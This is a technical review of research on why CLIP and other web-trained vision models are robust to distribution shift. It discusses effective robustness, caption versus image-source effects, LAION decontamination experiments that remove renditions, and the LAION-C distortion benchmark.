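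ImageNetV2 is a second test set, built by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. Typical ImageNet models lose 12 percentage points on it, so one that scores 75% on ImageNet should get about 63%. OpenAI's CLIP models lose only 6 points, so a CLIP model with the same ImageNet score would get 69%. Its effective robustness, which is its accuracy above that expected from its ImageNet score, would be 69 − 63 = 6 points. An ImageNet-trained model that scores 80% on ImageNet and 68% on ImageNetV2 is nearly as accurate on the shifted images, but its effective robustness is zero. People do about equally well on both sets, so on this shift CLIP is about halfway between typical ImageNet models and people.

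Effective robustness is harder to interpret for web-trained models, because their training data may not resemble ImageNet more closely than it resembles the out-of-distribution test. If CLIP trained on many sketches but few pictures of rare dog breeds, its effective robustness on sketches could be high partly because its ImageNet accuracy is low.

The distinction between effective robustness and raw accuracy also explains how two seemingly contradictory findings about CLIP can both be true. OpenAI's researchers found that architecture did not affect the effective robustness of their CLIP models on natural shifts. Geirhos and colleagues found that the ResNet-50 version had low raw accuracy in tests that mostly used computed distortions.

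### Captions and labels for the same images

CLIP differed from earlier models in at least five ways that might explain its robustness: the number of training images, the kinds of images, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive objective, which rewards matching each image with its own text. Fang and colleagues tried to isolate each one.

To test the effect of captions, the researchers needed images with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet comes from the photo site Flickr, so they looked up the original pages and recovered the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, a bit over a third of the ImageNet training set. The text includes the class name for 94% of them, though it can be quite indirect. One picture of a payphone is titled "A Phone Call at Night".

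They then trained CLIP on the images and captions, and an ordinary classifier on the same images and their labels, with a ResNet-50 as the image network in both cases. The classifier ended up far more accurate. For a fair comparison of robustness it has to be weakened, which Fang and colleagues did by training it on fewer images. These are the accuracies in per cent (ObjectNet shows household objects at odd angles and in odd places):

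| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

The caption model scores between the two weakened classifiers on ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R, below both on sketches, and above both on ObjectNet. Captions did not make the model more robust in general. Starting from OpenAI's text network, trained on 400 million captions, raised ImageNet accuracy to as much as 38.3% but added no effective robustness.

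The second experiment removes most of the language from a dataset on which CLIP does become more robust. YFCC-15M contains nearly 15 million Flickr images with English text. Fang and colleagues took a vision transformer already trained on these images with SimCLR, without any text. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, which gave them labels for 11% of the images, and fine-tuned the network on those. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. CLIP, trained on all the images and captions, reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had about the same effective robustness, and clearly more than models trained on ImageNet.

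The other candidate explanations for effective robustness did no better than captions. Fang and colleagues ran over a hundred tests with different prompts, including some made of random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model much less accurate, and mixing random guesses into a model's predictions has the same effect. Models trained with contrastive methods on ImageNet's images alone showed little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues relied on earlier work to assess the number of images. In that work, training on random subsets of a dataset had changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

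The remaining factor is the kinds of image in the training data, and Fang and colleagues conclude that it accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. The YFCC experiment supports this well, because models trained on the same images by two very different methods were similarly robust. The ImageNet-Captions experiment is weaker evidence, because accuracy on sketches was only 2.7%, so low that a benefit from captions would be hard to detect. The conclusion also doesn't identify which property of YFCC's images helps. Fang and colleagues call them more diverse, but they did not vary diversity separately.

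### Why more images can leave robustness unchanged

It may seem odd that the number of images should not matter, given the strong effect of large training sets in the regression. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, offer an explanation based on a very simple classifier with two classes. Training gives it the best rule for its training distribution plus some random error, and the error shrinks as the number of images *n* grows. Its accuracy on test set *i* is then the share of a standard bell curve that lies below

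*z*ᵢ = *k* × *s*ᵢ × √*n*.

The factor *s*ᵢ is higher if the test images resemble the training images and if their classes are easy to tell apart. The factor *k* depends on the training algorithm, among other things, but is the same for both test sets. Dividing *z*₂ by *z*₁ gives *z*₂/*z*₁ = *s*₂/*s*₁, which depends on neither *n* nor the training algorithm.

Suppose this ratio is 0.6 and the classifier has *z*₁ = 1 on the ordinary test. Its accuracy is then 84% on the ordinary test and 73% on the shifted images. Training on four times as many images doubles both values of *z*, which raises the accuracies to 98% and 88%. The ratio stays at 0.6, so the accuracy on the shifted images is still exactly what the ordinary accuracy predicts. Training on images that are more like the shifted test can raise the ratio. At 0.8, the classifier with 84% on the ordinary test would get 79% on the shifted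 one.

The two findings are compatible. Geirhos and colleagues compared models' raw accuracy with people's, and models' raw accuracy does improve with more training images. Fang and colleagues tested whether models do better than their ImageNet accuracy predicts.

The argument only works if the larger dataset has the same distribution as the smaller one. Going from ImageNet to the web adds drawings, advertisements and screenshots, which changes the distribution as well as the number of images. Real networks are also not linear, though the pattern seems to hold for them. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, compared 83 CLIP models with 127 others on ImageNet photographs sorted by what is unusual about them, such as colour, size or background. CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images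 all followed the same trend, while those trained on OpenAI's collection followed a different one. Neither collection was consistently better. The models were not trained for this comparison, but their training sets span a far wider range of sizes than those in any of the controlled experiments.

Tu and colleagues also found that, in seven pairs of CLIP models, the one fine-tuned on larger ImageNet pictures was more accurate on ImageNet but less accurate on stylised images. For the largest network, increasing the picture size from 224 to 336 pixels raised ImageNet accuracy from 88% to 89% and lowered accuracy on stylised images from 32% to 28%. This may partly explain why ViT-22B does worse on the human benchmark after fine-tuning on larger pictures.

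### Mixing image sources

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a mixture of many sources is best, as one might expect if the kinds of image matter most. They used six sources: Flickr (YFCC), LAION, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, Reddit, Wikipedia and Conceptual Captions, a filtered collection of web images. They trained the same CLIP model with a ResNet-50 on each, using between 5 and 15 million images.

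The best data source depended on the shift. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on sketches. Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, perhaps because its users post many casual photographs of their belongings. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-R. On ImageNetV2, whose pictures are much like ImageNet's, all six sources gave the same trend.

When Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 7.5 million images each from YFCC and LAION, effective robustness was between that of models trained on each source alone. The same was true when they used all 30 million images, and varying the proportions moved effective robustness smoothly from one source's level to the other's. For any given shift, adding a worse source to the best one reduces effective robustness.

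This suggests that a data source helps with the shifts whose images it resembles, and it is a problem for the view that diversity itself makes models robust. Such resemblance would also explain why web-trained models improved on so many tests at once, since the web contains images similar to those in most of them. A mixture of sources may still be the sensible choice for a model that has to handle all kinds of images, even if it is not the best choice for any one kind.

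### Does it matter what the captions describe?

Later work gives captions a larger role than Fang and colleagues did, but often measures something else. In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) compared CLIP with SimCLR, using the same images, image network and random alterations for both. They then tested each network with linear probes, which means they froze the network and trained a new final layer for each of about a dozen other tasks, such as identifying types of aircraft or flowers.

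Trained on about 120,000 photographs that paid annotators had carefully described, SimCLR averaged 56.0% accuracy on the new tasks and CLIP 57.5%. CLIP rose to 61.3% when each image had five captions and training used one at random each time the image came up. Web captions reduced accuracy when there were fewer than about 200,000 training images from Conceptual Captions or 500,000 from Flickr, and raised it when there were more. Flickr captions often leave out what anyone can see in the picture, and Santurkar and colleagues estimate that one descriptive caption is worth five Flickr captions.

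ImageNet-Captions has 464,000 images with Flickr text, just below the number at which such captions began to help with new tasks. Fang and colleagues may therefore have tested captions on too small a dataset. However, helping with new tasks is not the same as improving effective robustness, and the YFCC experiment avoids this weakness because it used 15 million images.

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, dispute Fang and colleagues' conclusion. Their mathematical argument starts from the usual example of a shortcut, in which most cows in the training photographs stand on grass. Grass varies much less in appearance than cows do, so it is easier for a classifier trained on labels to use. CLIP, by contrast, has to match each cow picture with its own caption. Grass doesn't help it tell one cow picture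 from another, so it has to learn about the cows.

In their simplified model, an image has one number for the animal and one for the background. The animal number is +1 for cows and −1 for the other class, plus random variation with variance σ². The background number is close to +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and it matches the class with probability *p*. If the captions describe the animal in full, CLIP's score for "cow" is

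(1 + σ²) × animal + (2*p* − 1) × background.

With σ² = 1 and *p* = 0.95, the animal has a weight of 2 and the background has a weight of 0.9. An average cow on sand scores 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, and CLIP recognises about 71% of cows on sand. If the captions contain only the class name, the text omits the variation among cows and the animal's weight drops to 1. The average cow on sand then scores 0.1, and CLIP recognises only 54% of them, which is hardly better than guessing.

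Xue and colleagues describe a second mechanism, in which the model learns about one class from captions for another. From an image of a wolf in front of a leafless tree, it can learn that trees need not have green leaves, provided the caption mentions the tree. They report that experiments on two captioned datasets support the theory.

The theory shows that captions can help, but how much they help in practice depends on how well they describe the picture, and web captions often describe it badly. The theory also applies only to the original form of CLIP, which classifies an image by choosing between text prompts. Training a final layer on labelled images again favours the shortcut.

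*Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the most tightly controlled recent comparison. It trained CLIP, which learns from images and captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone, with the same vision transformer, the same 10 million web images and the same number of passes. With linear probes, CLIP got 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, and DINO got 66.4% and 53.5%. Captions made a big difference only for fine distinctions, such as identifying car models, where CLIP got 74.7% and DINO 54.1%.

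Liu and colleagues interpret the nearly equal drops as agreeing with Fang and colleagues. But OpenAI's original CLIP shows no advantage on this test either. It loses 10.6 points on ImageNetV2, the same as the original DINO, which trained only on ImageNet. Because the test doesn't detect the original CLIP's robustness, it can't show much about where that robustness comes from. Liu and colleagues also attribute robustness to the scale of the data, but their matched pair doesn't test this because both models trained on the same 10 million images.

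Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* that more descriptive captions make CLIP more robust to class imbalance, where some classes are far more common than others in the training data. The paper is sometimes cited as evidence that captions matter for out-of-distribution robustness, but class imbalance is a different problem. Part of the benefit also doesn't need language, since an ordinary classifier gained similar robustness when it had to choose among a small random selection of classes at each training step.

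### Adding one style at a time

The clearest evidence on diversity comes from Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They started with a set that consists almost entirely of photographs and replaced some of them with clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches or quick doodles. The total number of images stayed about the same, as did the network and the training procedure. They tested each model on 15 kinds of object in one of the styles, with 345 possible answers. They also trained ordinary classifiers on the same images. These are the accuracies in per cent:

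| Training images | Sketches: CLIP | Sketches: classifier | Clip art: CLIP | Clip art: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5 | 15.0 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| Plus the four other styles | 30.1 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 30.8 |
| Plus the tested style, but not the 15 tested objects | 28.1 | 22.2 | 27.6 | 25.0 |
| Plus the 15 tested objects in the tested style | 44.3 | – | 36.6 | – |

Adding clip art, paintings, infographics and doodles to the training data raised CLIP's accuracy on sketches by 11 points, although none of the added images were sketches. Models can therefore apply some of what they learn from one style to another. Clip art and paintings helped, while infographics and doodles had little effect. CLIP still scored 14 points below the model trained on sketches of the objects in the test.

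This result is compatible with that of Nguyen and colleagues because the two studies make different comparisons. Kempf and colleagues compare a mixture with photographs alone, which are a poor source for a test on sketches, while Nguyen and colleagues compare a mixture with the *best* single source. A mixture can do better than photographs alone and still do worse than the best single source.

Kempf and colleagues conclude that CLIP, which is trained on captions, is slightly but consistently more robust than classifiers trained on labels. The raw accuracies they report are less consistent. When the training data included the other four styles but not the tested one, the classifier was more accurate on clip art, infographics, paintings and doodles, and CLIP was more accurate only on sketches. Any advantage of captions in these experiments is small compared with the effect of adding styles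 to the training data.

Accuracy depended heavily on the architecture, but adding more diverse images helped both architectures tested. Trained only on photographs, CLIP got 19.6% on sketches with a ResNet-50 and 5.9% with a small vision transformer. Adding the other styles raised these figures to 31.8% and 8.2%. The transformer did worse when trained on roughly half a million images, which is the opposite of what the 2021 averages would suggest, so it is hard to say which architecture is more robust in general. The pattern was much the same with a different contrastive objective.

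Kempf and colleagues were surprised to find that adding sketches of the other 330 objects to the training data made CLIP slightly worse at recognizing sketches of the 15 tested ones, apparently because it learned to associate sketches with those 330. When they instead used sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%.

CLIP failed mainly on doodles. After training on all the other styles and on doodles of some objects, it recognised 50.7% of doodles of those objects and 1.7% of doodles of the other objects. Kempf and colleagues identified the network's most important units for each style and found that doodles shared fewer of them with the other styles. The network seems to have learned to recognise doodles largely as a separate task, so training on photographs and paintings of the same objects helped little.

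## Retraining without images that resemble the test

Kempf and colleagues started with photographs and added other styles. Researchers at the University of Tübingen did the reverse. They took LAION, a set of web images in every common style, removed images that resemble the test images, and trained CLIP from scratch on the rest. CLIP recognised sketches almost as well as before when they removed only near-copies of the test images. When they removed all clear renditions, it lost about half its accuracy on renditions and almost none on photographs. So CLIP recognises drawings well largely because it trained on drawings, though these did not have to closely match the ones in the test.

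The two experiments deal with two kinds of contamination. Sample contamination means the training data contain the test images or near-copies of them. Domain contamination means the training data contain other images in the same style as the test images. If a test includes a pencil sketch of a violin, a copy of that sketch in the training set is sample contamination, and a pencil sketch of a teapot is domain contamination.

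### How closely LAION resembles the test images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured how alike two images are by comparing the lists of numbers that a trained CLIP model produces from them. For lists *a* and *b*, the similarity is

*s* = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (|*a*| × |*b*|),

where |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in *a*. It equals 1 for identical images and falls as their content or style diverges. A test image's nearest neighbour is the training image with the highest similarity to it.

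By this measure, ImageNet-Sketch is far less novel for a model trained on LAION than for one trained on ImageNet. For 98% of the sketches, LAION-400M contains a closer image than any in ImageNet's training set. The same is true for 17% of ImageNet's own test photographs. LAION-400M also contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches (1,553 of 50,889), while ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of only 0.04% (18 sketches). However, ImageNet's training set also contains near-duplicates of 2.7% of ImageNet's test photographs.

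Near-duplicates alone can explain at most 3.1 points of CLIP's accuracy on the sketches, even if CLIP got all of them right and would otherwise have missed every one. Images that are merely similar could matter more. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches without a close match in LAION (similarity 0.38) and 69% of those with a duplicate. But this correlation may instead arise because plain, typical drawings of common objects are both easy to recognise and likely to have look-alikes on the web.

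Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore retrained models on reduced versions of LAION-400M. They first cut it to about 200 million images by removing duplicates within the dataset, which hardly affected accuracy. They then removed 50, 100 or 150 million images from this smaller set, LAION-200M, choosing the images most similar to a test set, those least similar to it, or a random selection. Accuracy fell much faster when they removed the most similar images first, while removing the least similar half of the dataset caused no loss. A model trained on 100 million images chosen for their similarity to six ImageNet-type tests had an average accuracy of 50.7%, the same as one trained on all 200 million.

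Training images that resemble a test help with that test. The ImageNet-like images in LAION don't seem to be better training images for every task, because removing them sometimes raised accuracy on handwritten digits and house numbers.

### Removing the closest images

These cuts were too crude to show how much of CLIP's lead over ImageNet-trained models comes from similar images. To measure that, the training set should be no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. Mayilvahanan and colleagues took each test image *t* and found its similarity, *s*(*t*), to its nearest neighbour in ImageNet. They call the collection of these values for a whole test set the similarity gap. They then deleted every LAION image whose similarity to any test image *t* exceeded *s*(*t*). If the closest ImageNet picture to the violin sketch has a similarity of 0.6, they delete every LAION image whose similarity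 to the sketch is above 0.6, whether it is a copy of the sketch or a different sketch of a violin.

They also added ImageNet's own training images to LAION, so that both datasets would have exactly the same gap. These are the accuracies in per cent of CLIP models trained on the results:

| Images removed | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
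| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| Too close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| Too close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 45.1 |
| Too close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

Removing the 8.3 million training images closest to the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test by 5.4 points, to 44.8%. The drop is small compared with CLIP's lead over ImageNet-trained models, which typically get about 14% on the sketches when they match its ImageNet accuracy. For photographic tests such as ObjectNet, few images were close enough to remove (under 400,000 for each test), and accuracy hardly changed.

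Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches are not the main reason for CLIP's performance, and that CLIP learns more general features from a large and varied dataset. The table supports the first conclusion. The second was premature, because CLIP still had millions of other drawings to learn from. The researchers acknowledged that sketches of other animals and objects remained in the training set. They had not removed all sketches because it was unclear what counts as one (for example, whether a photograph of a tattoo does), and because they would have needed a classifier that hardly ever missed one.

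### Removing every clear rendition

A year later, the same five researchers and two new colleagues built a classifier to separate natural images from renditions. Their paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), defines the two by texture. An image is natural if the fine texture of real surfaces is visible, and a rendition if the texture is flat or simplified. Collages, images that are mostly text, and pictures with elements of both kinds are ambiguous. One of the researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by this rule, at up to 1,000 an hour. Two others relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority verdict matched the original label for 93%.

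They used these labels to train classifiers and set them to accept an image only when very confident. In validation, 98% of the images accepted as natural or as renditions were classified correctly, but the strict threshold meant that the classifiers accepted only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions. They then ran the classifiers on LAION-200M to produce two datasets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. The other 64% of LAION-200M went unused.

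The group then trained CLIP on LAION-Natural and, as a control, on a random sample of LAION-200M of the same size. In two further training sets they replaced some of LAION-Natural's images with renditions. They averaged accuracy over five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions. Since the rendition tests contain some photographs too, they also made cleaned versions of all the tests. These are the results in per cent:

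| 57 million training images | Photographs | Renditions | Photographs (cleaned) | Renditions (cleaned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9 | 22.0 | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 36.9 | 41.5 | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.6 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 39.6 |

On the cleaned tests, CLIP trained without renditions was less than half as accurate as the control on renditions, and slightly more accurate on photographs. Both models were trained on the same number of images, so the number can't explain the difference. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller training sets, down to 4 million images. At each size, CLIP trained without renditions reached about 40% of the control's accuracy on most of the cleaned rendition tests.

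Effective robustness, which is accuracy beyond what a model's ImageNet score predicts, shows the same split. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because an ImageNet-trained network got them wrong), CLIP trained on LAION-Natural was as robust as CLIP trained on ordinary LAION data. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the LAION-Natural model's robustness fell to about the level of ImageNet-trained models. The scores of ImageNet-trained models evidently don't depend on the few drawings in ImageNet, because ResNet-50 networks trained without ImageNet's non-photographs did no worse on renditions.

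When CLIP was trained on mixtures of natural images and renditions, replacing 13 million natural images with renditions nearly doubled accuracy on the standard rendition tests without lowering accuracy on photographs. Replacing another 3 million added only one more point. In a separate series, Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept the natural images fixed and gradually added renditions. The more natural images a model had, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so CLIP does learn something from photographs that it can use on drawings. But a small number of renditions helped more than a much larger number of additional photographs. For the best overall mixture, the paper's text recommends one to three natural images per rendition, while a figure caption recommends one to three renditions per natural image, so equal numbers fall within both ranges.

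### Why the two results differ

The group then used its classifiers to check the dataset from 2023. At the strict setting, 7.9% of the images in LAION-200M are renditions, or about 16 million. In the version without the images closest to the six test sets, the share is still 6.4%, or about 12 million, so three quarters of the renditions that the classifiers can identify remained. In ImageNet, the share is 0.4%, or about 5,000 images. These shares and counts are minimums, because the strict setting misses most renditions.

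So many survived because the 2023 method limits how close the closest training image may be to a test image, but not how many images may be almost as close. After the method removed everything too close to ImageNet-Sketch, LAION still had 8.9 million images whose similarity to a test sketch was over 90% of the permitted maximum, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues reported these numbers in 2023 and already suspected that the images near the limit had a large influence on CLIP's accuracy.

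The two results are therefore compatible. CLIP needs sketches in its training data to recognise a sketch, but not a near-copy of that sketch. The 2023 experiment may have found compositional generalisation, in which a model trained on photographs of violins and sketches of other things can recognise a sketched violin. Kempf and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2025, and their experiments support it. Even when nearly all the other training images were photographs, adding sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers raised CLIP's accuracy on sketches of the tested objects from 19.5% to 27.1%.

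They add that other factors may have contributed to the 2023 result, and at least one probably did. The 2023 method deleted a LAION sketch of a violin only if it was more similar to a test image than any ImageNet picture was, so sketches of violins in a different pose or style could remain. CLIP may have trained on many of these, which would have reduced its need to combine what it had learned separately about violins and sketches.

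*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) applies a stricter control to a related question. It tests CLIP only on combinations of concepts that occur in real-world benchmarks but never together in the pretraining data. The frequency in the title must be that of the individual concepts, since the combinations never appear in pretraining. CLIP does generalise to these combinations, but here too it works best with concepts that were common in its pretraining data.

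### Is out-of-distribution generalisation an illusion?

Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded in 2024 that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". This is mostly right for renditions. When drawings really were unfamiliar, CLIP lost most of its advantage over ImageNet-trained models of equal ImageNet accuracy.

CLIP kept its advantage on difficult photographs in both experiments, so the claim goes too far as a statement about OOD generalisation in general. LAION-400M contains no near-duplicates of ObjectNet's pictures of household objects in odd places, and removing the LAION images closest to them lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. Training without renditions did not reduce effective robustness on these photographs either. LAION may still contain many photographs of the same kind, taken casually in people's homes, and CLIP might do worse without them.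 Neither experiment removed such photographs, and it would be hard to define which ones to remove.

Some transfer to renditions also remained. CLIP trained on natural images got 17.8% on the cleaned rendition tests. The tests have between 200 and 991 classes, so guessing would give at most 0.5%. A few of the training images may not have been natural, since precision was somewhat lower (95%) on a second set of labelled images, but most of CLIP's accuracy on renditions probably comes from training on photographs.

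The strict filtering makes the size of the loss harder to interpret. A looser setting of the classifiers puts the natural share of LAION-200M at 61%, or about 120 million images, of which LAION-Natural contains fewer than half. The size-matched control accounts for the smaller number of images but not for how they were selected. The filter favours unmistakable photographs and discards borderline cases, such as a sculpture among real objects or a tattooed arm. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect that images combining natural and rendered elements would help a lot. The models trained on mixtures show that clear renditions are enough to restore CLIP's accuracy, but it is unknown whether they are necessary or whether borderline images could restore much of it without them.

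The group also did not control which objects appear in each dataset. If LAION-Natural contained few pictures of the tested objects, accuracy would fall for a reason unrelated to style. This probably explains little of the drop, because accuracy did not fall on photographs of largely the same objects.

The largest training set without renditions had 57 million images, and current models train on billions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold at that scale because the ratio of the model's accuracy to the control's was stable from 4 to 57 million images. That is a reasonable extrapolation, but if the ratio stays stable and the control improves with more data, the model trained only on photographs will improve too, and it might eventually recognise drawings quite well without having seen any.

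The result covers only renditions. Under the labelling rule, a blurry or grainy photograph counts as natural as long as its texture is visible, so many such photographs presumably stayed in LAION-Natural. The finding applies most directly to the sketches among the 17 image sets on which Geirhos and colleagues compared models with people, and it provides little evidence about noise or blur.

### Follow-ups that avoid retraining

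Later researchers have mostly accepted the finding and looked for harder tests. Training CLIP without a given style takes a lot of computing (the 2024 experiments took about 8,000 hours on high-end graphics processors), so Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to remove what an existing model had learned. They fine-tuned CLIP until its internal response to images from DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches, clip art and other styles, was indistinguishable from its response to random noise, while continuing ordinary training on 595,000 captioned web images to preserve its other abilities. The resulting model's accuracy was 45.5% on DomainNet's sketches and 53.0% on its clip art, compared with 57.2% and 67.0% for a model given only the ordinary training.

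This is a poor substitute for retraining. Accuracy on DomainNet's photographs also fell, from 80.7% to 73.3%, even though CLIP should not have forgotten photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch barely changed, from 31.5% to 30.7%. The model seems to have become worse at recognising DomainNet's images in particular, rather than losing its knowledge of sketches. Training a model to treat certain pictures like noise will also make it do worse on them, however well it generalises.

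Son and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 datasets. The less a dataset resembled ImageNet, the worse the results (a correlation of −0.76). But their measure of resemblance combines the images with the names of the classes. The images alone gave a correlation of only −0.10, compared with −0.61 for the class names, so the overall correlation is weak evidence about visual style.

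Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) re-examined the link between accuracy and similar training images in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*. They tested CLIP-based models fine-tuned on several styles, using images in a style left out of the fine-tuning. A test image's similarity to the nearest image in LAION-400M predicted accuracy only weakly. A much better predictor was how closely the original CLIP model had matched the test image to the text of its correct label. Accuracy was close to zero for the worst-matched images and nearly perfect for the best-matched. They infer that a similar image in the training data is not enough, and that the model must also have learned what that image shows.

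That is plausible, since many web captions don't name the object in the picture. But CLIP also classifies an image by how well it matches each label, so measuring its match with the correct label comes close to testing whether the original model already classified it correctly. The result does show that fine-tuning on new styles seldom helps with images that the model didn't learn to match to their labels in pretraining. This held for every fine-tuning method Teterwak and colleagues tried, and recent methods did no better on these images than older ones.

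### People have also seen drawings

Removing every drawing from CLIP's training data makes the test stricter for CLIP than for people, because the adults tested in the laboratory had seen drawings all their lives. A fair comparison would require people who had never seen a drawing.

Hochberg and Brooks (1962), in *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability*, came close to this with a single child. His parents taught him words using only toys and other solid objects. They kept pictures away from him as far as possible and never named one in his hearing. At 19 months he began to look for pictures himself, and he shouted "dog" when he saw a horse on television. The researchers then showed him 21 pictures of objects such as a car, a shoe and a key, nearly always presenting the line drawing of an object before any photograph of it. Two judges who had not been present tried to identify each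 picture from recordings of his answers. They did far better than chance, including on the line drawings.

The boy had seen some pictures, including roadside billboards, a Japanese print and a decal of babies on his high chair. But nobody had told him what they showed, whereas CLIP gets a caption with every drawing. His experience was also narrow compared with a web dataset. In *Characterizing the visual representation of objects from the child's view*, Yang, Sepuri and colleagues (2026) analysed 868 hours of video recorded from the viewpoint of 31 children aged 5 to 36 months and found that a few categories, such as cups and chairs, dominated what the children saw. If this one boy is typical, people need very little practice to recognise simple drawings, far less than CLIP does.

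Other observations suggest that practice matters for people too, at least with harder pictures. Preschool children usually can't recognise a photograph reduced to only black and white patches, even with the original next to it. Adults of the Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people with little exposure to pictures, have similar trouble. Most adults in societies where pictures are common recognise the reduced version easily once they have seen the original.

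The boy's toys may have helped him too. Each was a single colour or had plain areas of colour for things like hair and dress, so he had learned to recognise objects with little texture. LAION-Natural probably contains few images of such objects. His task was also much easier than CLIP's, because the judges chose among eight words, all for things he knew well, while CLIP had to choose among hundreds of classes. A CLIP model trained only on photographs might do quite well on his 21 cards if it had the same eight words to choose from.

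## Tests with distortions that are rare on the web

The experiments on drawings did not settle whether web-trained models cope with blur and noise only because they were trained on them. One way to test this without retraining a model is to invent distortions that hardly exist on the web. *LAION-C*, a benchmark by Fanfei Li and four colleagues, uses six such artificial distortions. The best model they tested named 67.5% of the pictures correctly, and the average person 47.0%. But nearly all of this lead comes from the three distortions that cover the object or change its lighting. On the three that scramble the picture, the best models and people do about equally well.

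### Why blur and noise are no longer unfamiliar

The usual test of distortions is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 changes to ImageNet's test photographs, at five strengths each. The changes fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather such as fog, and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. ImageNet's training photographs contain little of this distortion, so a model trained only on them has to generalise.

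The web contains many images with distortions like those in ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the names of these distortions and related terms, and easily found similar-looking pictures for all four groups. Recent models also do well on ImageNet-C, with average accuracy near or above 60% even at the higher strengths.

The search shows that LAION contains such pictures, but not how many. Measuring how much accuracy a model would lose without them would take a retraining experiment like the one for drawings. Familiarity could still explain a high score on ImageNet-C, yet developers continue to use the test. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents an image model trained without labels, reports the best ImageNet-C result of the models it compares.

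### The six distortions

Li and colleagues started with a larger pool of distortions and dropped those that models handled easily. All the pictures are 224 pixels wide, and each distortion has five levels:

| Distortion | What the program does | Weakest level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a piece of another photograph of similar average colour | Tiles 4 pixels wide | Tiles 28 pixels wide |
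| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short strokes, each in the average colour of its area and tilted to follow nearby edges | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Glitch | Slides random rectangles sideways, separates the colour channels and adds horizontal lines | 4 rectangles, moved by 8% of the picture's width | 20 rectangles, moved by 200% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens the cells of a 14 × 14 grid in alternation | By 50 steps on a scale of 255 | By 150 to 255 steps |
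| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes, hiding 62% of the object | 1,000 shapes, hiding 93% |
| Stickers | Pastes 16-pixel squares from other photographs in random places | 100 squares, hiding 66% of the object | 1,200 squares, hiding 92% |

The mosaic and the stickers add real texture from other objects, so a viewer has to ignore local detail and take in the whole. The vertical lines and the glitch destroy most of the texture. Recognising an object behind the shapes requires amodal completion, the ability to perceive a partly hidden object as a whole, which even infants have. The checkerboard tests whether a viewer can adjust to lighting that varies across the image.

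The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set, which researchers normally use to measure accuracy. There are 273 for each of 16 categories, some of which, such as snake, fruit and butterfly, were not in the 2021 benchmark. Applying six distortions at five levels each gives 131,040 test images. Models answer in the same way as in 2021.

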